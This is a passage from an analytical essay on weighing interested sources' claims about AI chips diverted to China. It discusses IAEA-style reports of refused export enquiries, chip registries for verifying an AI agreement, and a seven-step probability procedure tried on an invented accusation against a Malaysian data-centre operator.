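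The grades don't account for a source's stake in a claim, so anyone applying them to chip companies would need to add that. Each company would also need more than one grade. Nvidia might deserve a B on which server maker bought a batch of chips and an F on where those chips were a year later. Anthropic's claims about Claude accounts draw on logs its security staff can read, but its lobbyists took the claim about chips smuggled with live lobsters from news reports, so the two shouldn't get the same grade.

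A source's letter grade for reliability also depends on whether its earlier claims proved correct when checked. An intelligence officer may handle the same informant for years and learn which of his reports were right. Few claims about diverted chips have been confirmed or refuted, so most companies' grades would be based on only a few cases.

### Enquiries that exporters turn down

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are using nuclear material for weapons. Its inspectors compare what a state declares with what they find, but a state running a secret programme won't declare it. A government may also not know what companies are doing on its territory, for instance in a free-trade zone with few controls.

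Tarvainen (2009), in *Unfair Trade*, describes how the IAEA tried to fill this gap. After Libya's secret weapons programme came to light in December 2003, the agency set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade. In 2006 it began asking states for information about exports that they or their companies had refused, and about buyers' enquiries that companies had not filled. It reasoned that anyone building a secret programme has to buy some sensitive equipment on the open market, and so leaves traces.

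A company that makes vacuum pumps only has to report that somebody asked for a certain pump, gave a certain address and didn't get the pump. It doesn't have to decide whether the buyer is working on a bomb. Each supplier may see one slightly odd request, but the agency that receives the reports can notice that five suppliers got requests from the same address for five parts of the same machine.

The exporter also has fairly little at stake by then, since it has already given up the sale. It may want to show that it takes the rules seriously, because a violation can bring fines of up to $100 million and the loss of its export privileges. It therefore has some reason to report too many customers, though little reason to make one up.

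The scheme was limited when Tarvainen wrote. Reporting was voluntary and went through states, and the agency had approached only about 20 of them by the end of 2007. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 45 states coordinated their export controls, didn't regularly give the IAEA its list of refusals. Tarvainen ran the unit that wanted this information, so he had an interest in stressing its value. His account of how little the agency received is more reliable than his view of the information's value, because it doesn't make his unit look good.

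AI chips are harder to police through sellers' reports because so many people have ordinary reasons to want them. Suppose sellers receive 10,000 enquiries, 100 of them from front companies. If staff flag 80% of the front companies and 5% of the honest buyers, they will report 80 front companies and 495 honest buyers, so only about 14% of the reports will identify a front company. Reports from several sellers would help separate the two groups, but only if somebody could compare them.

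A list of refused enquiries would miss front companies that look respectable. In the Singapore fraud case, for example, Dell and Super Micro filled the accused buyers' orders. To catch such buyers, chip sellers would have to report completed sales that later began to look suspicious. Companies are much less willing to report those sales, because they have taken the money and may be liable.

### Company records in an international AI agreement

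Proposals for verifying an agreement on AI often start with tracking chips. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking large training runs combines records stored on the chips with monitoring of the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. A chip registry is the simplest form of supply-chain monitoring. The chip maker enters a serial number for each new chip, every later owner records where the chip is, and inspectors visit a random sample of sites to check that the chips are there.

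A chip registry is weakest at the first entry, because inspections can match the registry perfectly even if the chip maker left out a batch. Nvidia's claim to have counted every Megaspeed chip has the same weakness.

Inspectors could check the chip maker's records against those of its suppliers. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and other companies make the memory. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered 8.8 million stacks, enough for 1.1 million chips. If the registry lists only a million, somebody has to account for the other 100,000 through breakages, unused stock or missing entries. The suppliers depend on the chip maker for orders and might want to protect it, but to do so they would have had to falsify their invoices and customs forms long before inspectors asked for them.

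Even a registry kept honestly would leave some chips unaccounted for. A 1% error rate in a registry of a million chips would be 10,000 chips, almost five times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Inspectors would therefore have to decide in advance how large a discrepancy counts as evidence of cheating.

A registry that began with past sales records would have a worse problem because it would list many chips smuggled into China as being in Malaysia or the United States. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. The chips' current owners would have little reason to declare them unless the agreement included an amnesty. Without one, China might appear to break the agreement on its first day because of purchases that were legal in China.

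The Chinese government would have reason to distrust American companies' records, because the US government can demand Nvidia's files, prosecute its managers and decide whether it may export at all. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Whether or not Chinese officials believed the accusation, they would probably object to a verification system that relied on Nvidia's software to report the locations of Chinese data centres.

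Nvidia's interest in denying diversion would often help China, but Beijing couldn't count on it. A chip maker that needs export licences may find it wise to agree with the government that issues them, and Chinese officials couldn't easily tell when it was doing so.

Americans would have the same worry about Huawei's records. Huawei may ship 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia's sales figures include none of them. A registry would either have to rely on records from Huawei, which the US government has blacklisted, or miss a growing share of China's computing power.

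An inspectorate with staff from the United States, China and neutral countries could reduce the problem. It would need equal access to factories in Taiwan, China and the United States, and its Chinese inspectors would need to be able to visit American data centres. The exporting and importing states could also declare the same shipments separately, so that a false entry by one would not match the other's.

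Inspectors could also use company records the way the IAEA uses exporters' reports, to decide where to look. A finding that a state had broken the agreement would then have to rest on what the inspectors had seen themselves or on the accused state's own records. Similarly, the evidence of the trip to Cannes was persuasive because it came from Nippon. China might still reject such a finding, but it would have a harder time blaming an American company for it.

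### A procedure, tried on an invented accusation

In an invented example, an American AI laboratory alleges that a data-centre operator in Malaysia sent 300 of its 500 H100 servers to a developer in Shanghai, that the developer trained its latest model on them, and that Chinese officials knew. An analyst could deal with the accusation in seven steps.

1. **Split the claim into facts.** There are five. The operator received 500 servers, 300 of them have left, those 300 reached the developer, the developer trained its model on them, and officials knew.

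2. **Record each source's access and stake.** The laboratory competes with the developer and has no access to the operator's halls. It relies on a former employee of the operator. The operator knows whether the servers have left, but it may face prosecution if they have.

3. **Ask what the firm would say if the claim were false.** If the operator had only moved the servers to another building, the employee might still have seen them go, and the laboratory would probably still have repeated the story. The analyst gives the accusation a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so by the odds calculation explained earlier it counts for little.

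4. **Request the underlying records, preferably ones that are older than the dispute.** The laboratory hands over the employee's original message. It describes lorries taking away about 300 servers in June and doesn't mention Shanghai, so the laboratory must have inferred the last three facts. The message is more detailed than the analyst expected, and she raises the ratio for the second fact to 2. This replaces the 1.5, because the message and the accusation are the same evidence. The operator refuses to release its serial numbers and says that they are confidential.

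5. **Find a source with a different interest.** The local electricity company doesn't care who is believed. An H100 server uses up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 of them can draw about 5 megawatts. With the regulator's help, the analyst learns that the site's average demand fell from 4.5 megawatts in May to 2 megawatts in July. A big customer might have left, or the machines might be idle, but she thinks such a fall is five times as likely if the servers have gone.

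6. **Score past claims.** The laboratory has made 12 specific accusations in three years. Five turned out to be right and one wrong, and nobody knows about the other six. That is 83% of the settled cases but only 42% of them all. Four of the five successes concerned accounts on the laboratory's own service, where it had logs. On hardware it has been right once and wrong once, which gives the analyst no reason to change her ratio.

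7. **Report the judgement with and without the interested source.** The analyst began with a 20% probability that the servers had left. The electricity records raise it to 56%, and the laboratory's evidence raises it to 71%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that servers missing from this site would have gone to the Shanghai developer.

| Fact | Without the laboratory | With the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
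| 500 servers arrived (from customs records) | 98% | 98% |
| 300 have left | 56% | 71% |
| They reached the developer | 22% | 29% |
| The developer trained its model on them | No judgement | No judgement |
| Chinese officials knew | No judgement | No judgement |

An official reading this table has good grounds to request an inspection and delay the operator's next delivery, but no grounds to accuse the developer and no evidence about the Chinese government. A newspaper that received the same accusation might have reported all five facts as one story.

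The two columns also show how much the estimate depends on the laboratory. If the official would act at 71% but not at 56%, she is relying on the developer's competitor and should look for more evidence before acting. She should also check whether the laboratory chose this operator because it had heard about the fall in electricity use. If it had, the two pieces of evidence partly overlap, and the 71% is too high.

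### Whether this is too slow, or wastes what experts know

An official who must make her next licence decision by Friday may say she has no time for seven steps. The remaining 200 servers could be gone too before the electricity company replies.

The first three steps take an afternoon and need no outside help. They would have shown her that the laboratory had no direct access, which is enough to decide between a temporary measure and a permanent one. She can delay a shipment for two weeks while she waits for records, and release it if they clear the operator. The delay does harm, particularly to an honest operator with customers waiting, so she should set an end date.

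Specialists may have a better complaint about the procedure. Someone who has traced reseller networks for ten years may recognise a front company from small signs he can't easily write down, but the procedure gives him a low ratio because his employer sells AI models. Discarding his judgement would be foolish, since very few people outside the companies know as much.

The procedure keeps the expert's opinion in the second column, but a test could justify giving it a higher likelihood ratio. The analyst could give him 20 old cases with the names removed, ten involving fronts and ten involving honest firms. If he identifies nine of the fronts and wrongly flags one honest firm, his opinion has a likelihood ratio of about 9, whoever pays him. The test is small, and he may be more careful than usual if he knows he is being tested, but it measures his skill separately from his employer's interest.

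In many parts of the chip trade, nobody has 20 solved cases on which to test an expert, so the procedure will underrate some good experts. That is acceptable when a mistake could lead to sanctions or break up an international agreement, but often not when the expert is only suggesting which warehouse to visit first.
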